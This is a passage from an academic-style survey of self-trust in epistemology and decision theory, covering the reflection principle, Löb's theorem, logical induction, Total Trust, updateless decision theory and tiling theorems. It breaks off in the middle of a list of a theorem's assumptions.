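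Christensen concluded that a Dutch book made of bets at different times doesn't reveal a fault. Inconsistent beliefs at one time are a problem, he argued, but believing A and later believing its negation is no worse than two people disagreeing. Briggs replies that people couldn't plan or draw inferences unless their earlier and later selves fitted together better than two strangers do. Conditionalization requires such a fit but still allows people to change their minds.

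Van Fraassen kept the principle. Many of the critics' cases resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Van Fraassen (1995) answered these cases with a more general account of opinion that doesn't rely on Dutch books. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) takes the original principle to cover learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting.

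### Briggs's qualified principle

Briggs keeps the formula but restricts it to agents that satisfy two conditions:

- The agent is certain that it will update its credence in A by conditionalizing on whatever evidence it gets.
- The agent is certain that this evidence will be true.

The restricted principle follows from the laws of probability, given some idealising assumptions, such as that the agent knows its current credences exactly. An agent that satisfies both conditions knows that if its credence in A is r tomorrow, it will have learned something true that supports A to degree r by its present standards. Supposing that its credence will be r therefore amounts to supposing that it will have some evidence of that strength.

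The diner fails the first condition, because she will lose evidence she now has. LSQ could make you fail either condition, depending on how it works. If it raises your confidence beyond what your evidence supports, you fail the first. If it gives you false evidence that would justify the confidence, for instance by making you believe that God has told you that you can fly, you fail the second.

Another case is harder to dismiss. A scientist at a small university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position justifiably come to doubt such discoveries within three months. She expects to get good evidence and handle it well, so she satisfies both conditions. On the supposition that her credence will fall to 0.01, it should therefore already be 0.01. Some philosophers find this absurd, because expecting evidence against a hypothesis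 isn't the same as having it. Briggs accepts the result, and this seems right as long as the later doubts would rest on better evidence than the scientist has now.

Hardly anyone is certain of updating perfectly, so Briggs also gives a version for everyone else:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Here Dᵣ is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence that, in its current judgment, tomorrow's evidence would support. In Patrick Maher's example, you are 90% certain that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. The evidence then supports a credence of 0.95 in heads, but yours will be 1, so Dᵣ is 0.05 and your conditional credence should be 0.95. For our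 agent with the poor record, Dᵣ is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

As Briggs acknowledges, the formula holds for every agent with coherent credences (those that obey the laws of probability), so we can't use it to determine whether an agent trusts its later beliefs too much. But it does measure how much the agent distrusts them, and the sign of that measure shows whether the agent expects to be overconfident or underconfident.

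Dᵣ can also be zero either because the agent is confident that it will weigh its evidence correctly, or because it expects to weigh it badly but has no idea in which direction, so the errors it expects cancel out. Briggs calls agreement with the reflection principle in the second case a lucky coincidence. So an agent can trust tomorrow's credences in van Fraassen's sense and still have a low opinion of the process that will produce them.

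Briggs's account of the Dutch book relies on the difference between incoherence and self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and its negation is incoherent, because the two beliefs can't both be true. Someone who believes that she believes both is self-doubting. Her belief could be true, since people do hold contradictory beliefs, and she may have good evidence for it. But she must be wrong about something, because if she is right about what she believes, she is wrong about either A or its negation. Briggs argues that the Dutch book for conditionalization reveals incoherence, while the one for the reflection principle reveals only self-doubt. On this view, our agent loses 0.10 because it correctly foresees that it will be overconfident.

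### When the agent is unsure which credence is right

In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, Elga (2013) considers an agent's doubt about which credences it would be rational to have now, rather than about which credences the agent has.

In Elga's example, ground control warns Bill, a perfectly rational pilot, of a 99% chance that his air will soon be short of oxygen. A shortage would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. His air stays normal, but until he learns this, he should doubt whether his credences are rational, even though they are.

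How should such doubts affect his other beliefs? A natural rule is that if P is a rational agent's credences and P′ is any set of credences that might be ideal for it, then

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H)

Under this rule, an agent that thinks the ideal credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9 would have a credence of 0.8. But the rule doesn't allow Bill's doubts. If H is the claim that P′ is ideal, the left side is 1, so P′ must assign credence 1 to the claim that P′ is ideal. The same goes for every other candidate, so the agent must be certain that rational credences include no doubt about their own rationality.

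Elga's revision is

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal)

We can think of the candidates as a panel of people who each claim to be an expert. You suppose that one of them, Sherlock, is the real expert. Sherlock may lack this information, so you should adopt the credences he would have if he had it.

The difference matters when you glance at a clock that has no markings and a minute hand that moves in one-minute jumps. It reads 12:17. You are 99% confident of H, the claim that the time is 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18, but your eyesight isn't good enough to tell these three times apart. If the time is 12:18, you should have divided your confidence equally among 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19, and your credence in H should have been only about 0.66. So 0.99 is certainly not too low and probably too high. Under the first rule you should therefore lower it, but under Elga's you can keep it, because 0.66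 is the ideal credence only if the time is 12:16 or 12:18, and H is true in both cases.

Most overconfident agents can't use this defence. Elga contrasts the clock with Pangloss, who is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed and knows that he is often overconfident about good outcomes and never underconfident. Learning that 0.66 was the right credence would give him no evidence that the talks will succeed. Likewise, if our valve agent learns that the right credence is 0.7, it gains no evidence that the valve is safe.

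### A sentence about its own credence

An agent can know exactly what its credences are without being right to have them. If an agent has credence 0.9 in a claim and is certain that it does, conditioning on the fact that it has this credence leaves the credence at 0.9. The agent therefore satisfies the reflection principle for its present credences automatically, even if most of the claims to which it gives credence 0.9 are false. An agent can also trust credences it doesn't know, as when it decides tonight to go by whatever it concludes from the gauge tomorrow.

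Knowing all of one's credences exactly seems a modest requirement by comparison, but it leads to a contradiction. Gödel's coding, which gave us the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem, also gives us a sentence S that is equivalent to

"My credence in S is below 0.5."

Suppose that the agent has coherent credences, knows what S states, and is certain of the exact value of each of its credences. If its credence in S is below 0.5, it is certain of this and therefore certain that S is true, so its credence in S is 1. If its credence in S is 0.5 or more, it is certain that S is false, so its credence in S is 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no credence in S is possible under these assumptions.

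### Calibration to within 0.01

Christiano had asked in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* how an agent could express confidence in its own calibration. For a claim A, a probability p and a time T, let

- S₁ be "at time T, I believe A with probability p", and
- S₂ be "at time T, I believe A with probability p, and A is true".

An agent believes itself calibrated about A if, for every p, its credence in "I assign A credence p, and A is true" is exactly p times its credence in "I assign A credence p". Dividing by the second credence gives the reflection principle, which says that the agent's credence in A, conditional on its assigning A credence p, is p. Christiano thought Löb's theorem made this principle impossible to satisfy. With p = 1, the agent would be certain that if it came to believe A with probability 1, A would be true, and he expected the rest of Löb's proof to follow.

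He therefore proposed a tolerance, requiring the credence in S₂ to be between (p − 0.01) and (p + 0.01) times the credence in S₁. He left open whether this still led to contradictory beliefs, and whether it was enough to make an agent keep itself running and work on improving itself.

We can answer the first by applying his condition to a sentence like S that refers to the agent's credence at time T. Suppose the agent stores its credences to a fixed number of decimal places. It must then give some exact value p a positive chance of being its credence in S at T. If p is below 0.5, S is true, and the ratio of the credence in S₂ to the credence in S₁ is 1. If p is 0.5 or more, S is false and the ratio is 0. The ratio is never within 0.01 of p, and even a tolerance of 0.4 would not be enough. The condition fails because Christiano loosened how often the belief has to be true, but S₁ still gives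 the belief's probability exactly.

Another difficulty, which one reader of his post pointed out, is that a tolerance of 0.01 is very large for unlikely events. An agent that gives a lottery ticket a one-in-a-million chance of winning could regard a chance of half a percent as compatible with its calibration, and buy the ticket. Another reader noted that errors tend to be correlated. Someone who overrates one piece of evidence for a god will probably overrate the next, and may end up with what looks like overwhelming evidence. Believing that one is calibrated about each claim separately doesn't rule this out.

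### Knowing one's credences almost exactly

In 2013 Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz showed that an agent can have coherent credences and know them with errors smaller than any positive number. Their condition is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

An agent whose credence in φ is 0.9 is then certain that its credence lies between 0.899 and 0.901, and that it lies in every narrower range around 0.9, but it need not be certain that its credence is exactly 0.9.

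This gap allows the agent to have a consistent credence in S. If its credence in S were below 0.5, it would be certain of this and therefore certain of S. If its credence were above 0.5, it would be certain that S is false. Both cases are contradictory, but at exactly 0.5 the condition doesn't require the agent to be certain which side of 0.5 its credence is on. Its credence in S is therefore 0.5, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that this credence is very slightly lower.

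Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief, which is easy to check for such an agent. Say that the agent fully believes a sentence if it gives that sentence credence 1. Its credence in 2 + 2 = 5 is 0, so it is certain that this credence is below 0.1, and so that it doesn't fully believe 2 + 2 = 5. It is therefore certain that "if I fully believe that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", without believing that 2 + 2 = 5. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove the corresponding sentence about itself, "if I can prove that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5". The agent is certain of the conditional for every φ, because either it fully believes φ and is certain of the second half, or it doesn't and is certain that the first half is false.

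Löb's proof fails here at Fact A (a system that proves X also proves that it proves X). By the same reasoning as for S, the agent has credence 1 in the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 1". So it fully believes the sentence while being certain that it doesn't fully believe it. If we count a credence of 0.9 as belief, Fact B fails too, since credences of 0.9 in X and in "if X, then Y" guarantee a credence of only 0.8 in Y.

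This gives the agent only a limited kind of trust in itself. It is certain of these conditionals because it can look up its present credences, but the result doesn't require those credences to be right. Nearly all the claims it believes at 0.9 could be false. The agent also has no later self that might know more. Its credences are already coherent, so it gives credence 1 to every theorem of its axioms, however long the proof. The result, proved with a fixed-point theorem, establishes only that such credences exist, and no program could compute them.

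The agent can't even be certain that it meets the condition. If it were certain that its credences are coherent and meet the condition, it could work through the argument about S and conclude that its credence in S is exactly 0.5. It would then be certain that S is false, so its credence in S would be 0 rather than 0.5.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that gives credences to mathematical claims before it can prove them and revises those credences as it computes for longer. Such a program does have a later self that knows more, even if it never observes anything new.

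Each day, the program assigns a credence to every sentence of a formal language, while a slow process feeds it theorems. We treat its credence in a sentence as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Traders buy and sell these shares using strategies that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A program is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a program that meets this criterion and derived their results about self-trust from the criterion alone.

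A logical inductor learns its own credences, with errors that shrink over time. If it is given a new version of the sentence "my credence in this sentence today is below 0.5" each day, its credences in these sentences approach 0.5. Each credence is the price of a share that pays out if the sentence is true. If the price stayed noticeably below 0.5, traders would profit by buying, and if it stayed above, they would profit by selling. The price settles so close to 0.5 that no trader can predict which side of 0.5 it will be on.

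The self-trust theorem concerns what the program believes on day n about its credences on a later day m. It uses the following terms:

- φₙ is a sequence of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write out in polynomial time. Finding out whether they are true may take far longer.
- m = f(n) is the later day. The function f must satisfy f(n) > n, and a program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).
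- pₙ is a sequence of fractions between 0 and 1, which may depend on the prices so far in a continuous and efficiently computable way.
- δₙ is an efficiently computable sequence of positive fractions.
- Pₘ(φₙ) is the credence in φₙ on day m, and Eₙ gives the program's expected values on day n.
- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Ind(x > p; δ) is 0 if x is at most p, rises in a straight line as x goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 above that. It is a blurred version of "x is greater than p".

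The theorem is

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ; δₙ)] ≳ₙ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ; δₙ)]

The sign ≳ₙ means that the left side may fall short of the right on any given day, but any shortfall tends to zero as n grows. When the expected value on the right isn't close to zero, we can divide both sides by it. The result is roughly that the program's present credence in φ, on the supposition that its later credence in φ will be above p, is at least p. This is a one-sided version of the reflection principle. Total Trust extends this lower bound to estimates of any quantity, and endorsement applies the same sort of formula to a process in general.

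For an illustration, suppose that φₙ is "valve n is safe", and that a long calculation from measurements on file settles it. The program can't finish the calculation on day n, but it will have thought about it for longer by day 2n. Let p be 0.9 and δ be 0.01. On day n, the program expects one of three things:

| Credence on day 2n | Chance of this, as seen on day n | Value of Ind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 1 |
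| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |

The right side of the theorem is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The left side is the program's credence that the valve is safe and that its own later credence will be 0.97, so this must be at least 0.27, apart from the vanishing error. Since the program gives that later credence a 0.3 chance, learning that its credence will be 0.97 would make it at least 0.27 / 0.3 = 0.9 confident that the valve is safe. By a related theorem, its present credence that the valve is safe is approximately the average of its possible later ones, which is 0.631.

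Suppose instead that it behaved like our agent with the poor record and had a conditional credence of only 0.7. A share that pays 1 if the valve is safe and the later credence is 0.97 would then cost 0.21. A trader could buy that share and raise 0.27 by selling 0.9 of a share that pays 1 if the later credence is 0.97, which leaves 0.06. If the later credence is 0.97, the trader owes 0.9 but can sell a share in φₙ for 0.97. Otherwise both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 0.06. If the program kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. Van Fraassen's bookmaker profits in much the same way, by trading on a gap between tonight's conditional credence and tomorrow's price.

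The theorem covers only credences that come from the same undisturbed program, so the forgetful diner and the LSQ taker are not counterexamples to it. If someone might tamper with the program between day n and day 2n, the theorem doesn't apply to what the altered program would believe.

The blurring in Ind is needed for sentences like S. Let φₙ be "my credence in this sentence on day m will be below 0.5". Supposing that its later credence is exactly 0.5, a logical inductor will give φₙ a credence near 0, because φₙ is then false. It is right to disagree with its later self here. Supposing only that the later credence is extremely close to 0.5, it will give φₙ a credence of about 0.5. Christiano's tolerance of 0.01 failed because he blurred the wrong part of the condition, and the theorem blurs the other part.

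All of this holds only in the long run. The theorem doesn't give a day by which the shortfall will be small, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they have only poor bounds on how quickly the program's credences improve. If we replaced its first million days of credences with random numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days. So we can't use the theorem to decide on day n whether the program's 0.9 deserves trust. The theorem is also about endless sequences of sentences, so it gives no guarantee for any one valve.

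As Garrabrant and colleagues note, a logical inductor also isn't a decision-making algorithm, and it doesn't even decide what to think about. In the illustration, it has a credence of 0.631 that the valve is safe and expects its credence to be better informed by day 2n. With the payoffs from the original valve example, opening the valve now would be worth about −8, and waiting could well be worth more than leaving it shut for good. But the program has no gains or losses, and the theorem doesn't determine whether an agent that used these credences would wait, or would let its later self open the valve.

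## Trust in action: letting one's later self decide

An agent with payoffs as well as credences may be able to interfere tonight with what it will do tomorrow. Demski and colleagues divide an agent into moments, each of which makes a single decision. In their definition, one moment, the trustor, trusts another, the trustee, if it does not prefer to modify the trustee when it has the opportunity. An agent that could lock the valve's control panel tonight trusts tomorrow's self if it would rather leave the panel unlocked or is indifferent.

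A set of properties *tiles* if an agent's earlier selves trust its later selves with any modification that could destroy those properties. A property seldom tiles alone. For example, if an agent is careful with valves because it dislikes losses, its carefulness will last only if its dislike of losses does too.

The definition also covers trust between two agents. A program trusts a person in this sense if it has no preference for interfering when that person tries to shut it down. Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems will eventually apply to people and AI systems, but they begin with idealised agents. MATS's research profile *Abram Demski* describes an agent trusting itself as the simpler case, but already difficult.

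### Whether to lock the panel

Suppose the agent will read a gauge tomorrow. Tonight it thinks that after the reading, its credence that the valve is safe will be either 0.9 or 0.3, with a 50% chance of each. The payoffs are the same as in the original example, so tomorrow's self will open the valve at 0.9 and leave it shut at 0.3. Tonight, the agent can lock the valve open, lock it shut, or let tomorrow's self decide.

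The best option depends on what the agent would infer from a later credence of 0.9. If it trusts tomorrow's beliefs, it is 90% confident that the valve is safe, supposing that its credence will be 0.9. If it goes by its poor record, it is only 70% confident on that supposition. In both cases, we assume that it is 30% confident supposing that its later credence will be 0.3.

| Option tonight | Expected value if 0.9 means 0.9 | Expected value if 0.9 means 0.7 |
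|---|---|---|
| Leave tomorrow's self free | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Lock the valve shut | 0 | 0 |
| Lock the valve open | −10 | −15 |

The agent's later self will open the valve half the time. Each opening is worth +5 in the first case and −5 in the second, so leaving the later self free is worth +2.5 in the first case and −2.5 in the second, as the top row shows. The agent that trusts its later beliefs therefore leaves its later self free, while the agent with the poor record locks the valve shut and would give up as much as 2.5 to do so.

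An agent can trust its later self to act even if the 0.9 isn't exactly right. Let q be the agent's credence tonight that the valve is safe, supposing that tomorrow's credence will be 0.9. Leaving tomorrow's self free is then worth 0.5 × (50q − 40) = 25q − 20, which is positive whenever q is above 0.8. An agent whose q is 0.85 expects a credence of 0.9 to be overconfident, but it still has no reason to use a lock, because the overconfidence won't change what it does.

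The answer also depends on which modifications are available. If the agent with the poor record could only lock the valve open, it would leave tomorrow's self free, since its expected loss would be 2.5 instead of 15. It would then count as trusting tomorrow's self with respect to that modification, despite its low opinion of tomorrow's judgement.

### Good's theorem on free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected value never does worse, by its own present expectations, if it waits for free information before it chooses. Let a stand for an option, e for something the agent might learn, p(e) for its present credence that it will learn e, and u for its payoff. If it chooses now, it can expect at best

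maxₐ Σₑ p(e) · E(u | a, e)

If it learns e first, it can expect

Σₑ p(e) · maxₐ E(u | a, e)

In the first expression, the agent has to pick the same option whatever e turns out to be. In the second, it can pick the best option for each e, so the second expression is at least as large. The second is strictly larger if some piece of evidence would make a different option better than the one the agent would choose now. In the valve example with well-calibrated credences, the best option tonight is to leave the valve shut, which is worth 0, while choosing after the gauge reading is worth 2.5.

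Good's theorem about information also gives an argument for leaving one's later self free to decide, because the later self will have the information. The argument works only if the later self chooses the option that is best by tonight's conditional expectations. It will do so if it conditionalizes on true evidence, as in Briggs's version of the reflection principle, and wants the same things as tonight's self.

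An overconfident later self fails the first requirement, and one that earns a bonus for each valve it opens may fail the second. Tonight's agent might agree with this later self about every valve, but if the bonus is large enough, the later self will open the valve even at a credence of 0.3. By tonight's payoffs, leaving the later self free to choose is then worth −10, the same as locking the valve open.

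The two expressions also use the same p(e), which assumes that the agent's decision to wait or to bind itself does not affect what it is likely to find. This assumption seems obvious when the agent is reading a gauge, but it fails when somebody else is predicting the agent's choice.

### Total Trust

Good's argument requires the later self to update perfectly, but an agent might want to leave a decision to someone whose credences are good but imperfect. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and Salow (2021) looked for the exact condition under which an agent should prefer to make any decision using someone else's credences instead of its own. They called it *Total Trust*.

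The condition uses estimates of quantities, such as the payoff from opening a valve. Let E₀ be the agent's estimates tonight and E₁ the estimates of the person or later self it might rely on. The agent totally trusts E₁ if, for every quantity X and every number t that E₁'s estimate of X might reach,

E₀(X | E₁(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

On learning that the other's estimate of X is at least t, the agent's own estimate of X must be at least t.

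Let X be the payoff from opening the valve, and let t be 0. Tomorrow's self opens the valve if its estimate of X is at least 0. Under Total Trust, given that tomorrow's self would open the valve, tonight's agent also expects a payoff of at least 0 from opening it, so it gains nothing by locking the valve shut. Applying the condition to −X shows that it gains nothing by locking the valve open either. If the condition failed for X at t = 0, tonight's agent would expect a loss given that tomorrow's self would open the valve, and it would want to lock the valve shut.

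Molinari (2023) notes in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* that the other values of t add nothing new, since we can always subtract t from X. Total Trust is therefore the same as being willing to leave every take-it-or-leave-it gamble to the other's judgement. Dorst and colleagues extend the connection to decisions with any number of options.

The word "every" makes this condition demanding. The agent that treats its later credences of 0.9 as if they were 0.85 lets its later self decide about this valve. But suppose that opening an unsafe valve would lose 70 instead of 40. Tomorrow's self, with a credence of 0.9, would expect a gain of 2 and open the valve, while tonight's agent, using 0.85, would expect a loss of 2 and lock it. Total Trust rules out such disagreements for all possible payoffs.

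### Between two reflection principles

If tomorrow's self will know its own credences exactly, Total Trust in the valve example requires q to be exactly 0.9, just as the reflection principle does. We have seen why q can't be lower. It can't be higher either, as we can show with a gamble that pays 0.9 if the valve is unsafe, costs 0.1 if it is safe, and is off unless tomorrow's credence is 0.9. Tomorrow's self will value this gamble at exactly 0 whatever its credence is, so tonight's agent must value it at 0 or more, which is possible only if q is at most 0.9.

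The reflection principle and Total Trust differ when the later self is unsure of its own credences. Suppose that tonight's credence that the valve is safe is 0.5. Tomorrow's credence will be 0.8 if the valve is safe and 0.2 if it isn't, but tomorrow's self won't be able to tell which of these credences it has. Supposing that tomorrow's credence will be 0.8, tonight's agent can be certain that the valve is safe. The reflection principle forbids this because it requires a conditional credence of exactly 0.8, while Total Trust allows it because 1 is at least 0.8. Total Trust seems right here, since tomorrow's credence will be closer to the truth than tonight's either way, and tomorrow's self would make better decisions.

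In the reverse case, tomorrow's credence that the valve is safe will be 0.2 if it is safe and 0.8 if it isn't. Nobody should leave a decision to such a self, but it passes Elga's revised test. If tonight's agent supposes that tomorrow's credence will be 0.2, the agent is certain that the valve is safe, and tomorrow's self would be certain too if it learned that its credence was 0.2. Total Trust fails here, because a later credence of 0.8 would show that the valve is unsafe. Dorst and colleagues therefore place their conditions between the reflection principle, which they consider too strong, and revised principles like Elga's, which they consider too weak.

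They also proved that an agent totally trusts another exactly when it expects the other's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on every *strictly proper* measure of accuracy. A measure is strictly proper if an agent with coherent credences always expects its own credences to score better than any other specific credences it could choose now.

A lower expected error on one measure of accuracy isn't enough to justify leaving a decision to one's later self, as the poor record shows. We can measure a credence's error as the squared difference between it and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Tonight's credence that the valve is safe is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. Tomorrow's credence has a slightly lower expected squared error of 0.23. Yet leaving the valve to tomorrow's self has an expected value of −2.5, because tomorrow's credence is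 more accurate on average but wrong in the range that matters for this valve.

Molinari gives a new proof that makes it easier to see why the result holds. He uses Jason Konek's measure of inaccuracy, which adds up the gambles that someone would wrongly accept or refuse, each weighted by the amount at stake. The measure also allows some gambles to count more than others. If an agent lacks Total Trust in another, letting the other decide on some gamble would go badly, and a weighting that emphasises gambles close to that one makes the other score as less accurate.

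### Newcomb's problem

An agent can agree with its later self about everything and still want to bind it. In *Newcomb's problem*, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

*Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. When the agent chooses, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and taking the transparent box as well adds $1,000 either way. The agent therefore takes both boxes and can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

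Suppose the same agent considers the problem the day before the prediction. If it could bind itself to take only the opaque box, this would affect the prediction, and it could expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. According to causal decision theory, it should pay up to $979,000 to bind itself.

The agent doesn't distrust its later self's beliefs. They both know how reliable the predictor is and that the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever is in the other one, and they both expect the later self to take both boxes if nothing binds it. Good's argument fails because the chance of finding a full box depends on whether the agent has bound itself, so p(e) is no longer the same in the two expressions.

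Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory that recommends switching to another one as in some sense inconsistent, and give causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem as an example. A defender of causal decision theory could reply that paying to bind oneself is consistent, since at each moment the agent picks the action with the best effects. That may justify each choice, but the defender still concedes that the earlier agent would modify the later one if it could, which is a lack of trust under the definition.

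### Updateless decision theory

The main rival to causal decision theory is *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. An agent that follows it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, since this would be good news about the contents of the opaque box. But the agent may still want to bind its later self.

In *counterfactual mugging*, a problem proposed by Vladimir Nesov, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so the agent should refuse under both causal and evidential decision theory. An agent that follows either theory should therefore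 pay up to $45 before the toss to bind itself to hand over the $10. Without this commitment, its later self would refuse after heads, against the earlier self's wishes, because it had learned something true and updated on it correctly.

*Updateless decision theory*, introduced by Wei Dai in 2009, recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to if it had considered in advance that it might face this situation. The agent works this out from its *prior*, the credences it had before observing anything, without updating them. It hands over the $10 on heads without needing to bind itself beforehand.

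An updateless agent also has no need to lock the valve. If it gets a high gauge reading tomorrow, it will use its prior to evaluate the rule "open the valve after a high reading", rather than use its new credence of 0.9 to evaluate opening the valve. If its prior takes account of the poor record, the rule is worth −2.5, and the agent leaves the valve shut. Tonight's agent can let tomorrow's self decide without trusting tomorrow's beliefs, because tomorrow's self will decide using tonight's credences.

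The agent then depends heavily on its prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* acknowledges that updateless decision theory "in some senses, does not learn". An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, as it does to the gauge reading, but sometimes it will deliberately ignore it. Demski and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias the agent doesn't know and can estimate from some practice tosses:

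- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11.
- If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and treat the coin as fair.

So the agent uses its evidence exactly when the predictor does.

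Some philosophers think the theories don't really compete, because updateless decision theory evaluates policies (rules that specify an action for each observation), while causal and evidential decision theory evaluate single actions. In *Coherent Care*, Demski disagrees, arguing that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set some of its decisions against others. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only for agents that would leave the small one behind even if they saw that the large one was empty. Causal and evidential decision theory both advise an agent that sees an empty large box to take the small one, but an agent that would refuse never sees the large box empty.

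One reader replied that the predictor should instead consider what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, in which case an agent that sees it empty should obviously take the small one. That is a different problem, and an updateless agent could take the small box there too, so the reply doesn't weaken the theory. Demski himself raises a more serious problem, which is that updateless decision theory requires a prior, and it is unclear what a real agent's prior is or which mathematical truths it should already include. Causal and evidential decision theory can be applied using the agent's current state, although the causal theory also requires information about what causes what.

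### Two buttons

An agent's earlier and later selves can fail to trust each other even when they have the same prior and goals. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs throughout.

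Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, now called UDT 1.0, selects one action at a time. At each observation, it picks the action that would have the highest expected value under the prior if the agent took it there. Let g be the agent's prior credence that its other choice is green. Pressing green then has an expected value of 10g and pressing red has 5(1 − g), so the agent presses red if g is below 1/3.

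If the agent presses red both times because it expects its other self to press red, its expectation is correct, and each choice is the best response to the other. But it gets $5 when it could have had $10, because it has no way to coordinate the two choices. Before the experiment, it would therefore pay up to $5 to bind both choices to green.

The problem arises only because the agent can tell the two occasions apart. If they looked exactly the same, choosing an action for one would mean choosing it for both, and UDT 1.0 would press green. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, solves the problem more generally by choosing a whole policy. Pressing green on both occasions is the best policy, so the agent adopts it.

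### Trust from a single choice

In 2024, Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that he knew of no tiling theorem for updateless decision theory. *Understanding Trust*, which he co-wrote, later gave several as mathematical sketches, using a simple model of self-modification. A *self-modifying action* fixes what the agent will do at certain other observations, as when locking the panel tonight fixes what happens after tomorrow's gauge reading. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, like pretending to turn the key. A policy's *effective policy* is what the agent would do once every modification has taken effect, with each self-modifying action replaced by its counterpart.

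The first theorem is about UDT 1.1 and assumes only *Policy Fairness*, the condition that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected value. An agent can be rewarded or punished for what it does, but not for how it comes to do it. For example, it would be fair to punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in a particular programming language.

Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that leads to the same behaviour without it. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy is just as good, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself.

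"Strictly" allows for ties, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave itself alone. Policy Fairness also excludes Christiano's choice between deducing and guessing, because guessing saves energy. The assumption requires two agents' policies to be equally good if they open the same boxes, even if one agent uses more energy.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying for another reason. A single calculation selects the agent's response to every possible observation, so the agent never has to rely on a decision that it will only work out later. They want tiling results to respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the *Vingean Principle*, which requires such results to allow for a trustor that can't predict what the trustee will do. A powerful agent could hardly plan its response to every situation in advance, so it would have to do some of its thinking when a situation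 arose.

### Assuming the trust that needs explaining

UDT 1.0 leaves later choices to be made later, so it is a better test. But the button case shows that it can have good reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. The second theorem keeps Policy Fairness and adds *Policy Coordination*, which assumes that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's actions, considered on its own, looks at least as good as what the agent actually does.

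An agent that presses red twice violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is a better policy, but the agent judges pressing green on one occasion to be worse than pressing red.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every action that leaves it unmodified.
2. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is exactly as good as its actual policy.
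3. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's action at this observation is then at least as good as the self-modifying action.
4. But the effective policy contains no self-modifying actions, so this contradicts the first step.

The theorem does little to explain self-trust, as the paper admits. Policy Coordination comes close to stating that the agent's choices are already good from its own point of view, in which case it naturally has no wish to change them. The result doesn't depend on how the agent makes its decisions. The paper attributes the agent's self-trust to "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

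### Reasoning about one's own decision procedure

The third theorem, again for UDT 1.0, tries to derive trust from the agent's knowledge of how it decides. Take a lock that would keep the valve shut tomorrow if the gauge reads high. The theorem makes five assumptions, which amount to the following here:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** The lock changes the agent's response to one other observation, the high reading, and does not force any further self-modification.
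- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Using the lock is worth exactly as much as pretending to use it and then leaving the valve shut anyway after a high reading.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Consider the best pair of actions, one for tonight and one for a high reading. The agent expects to do at least as well as this pair if it acts as well as it can tonight and then, after a high reading, does "whatever the best pair contains", even though it doesn't know what that is.
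- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the action that looks best by itself after a high reading is also the one in the best pair.
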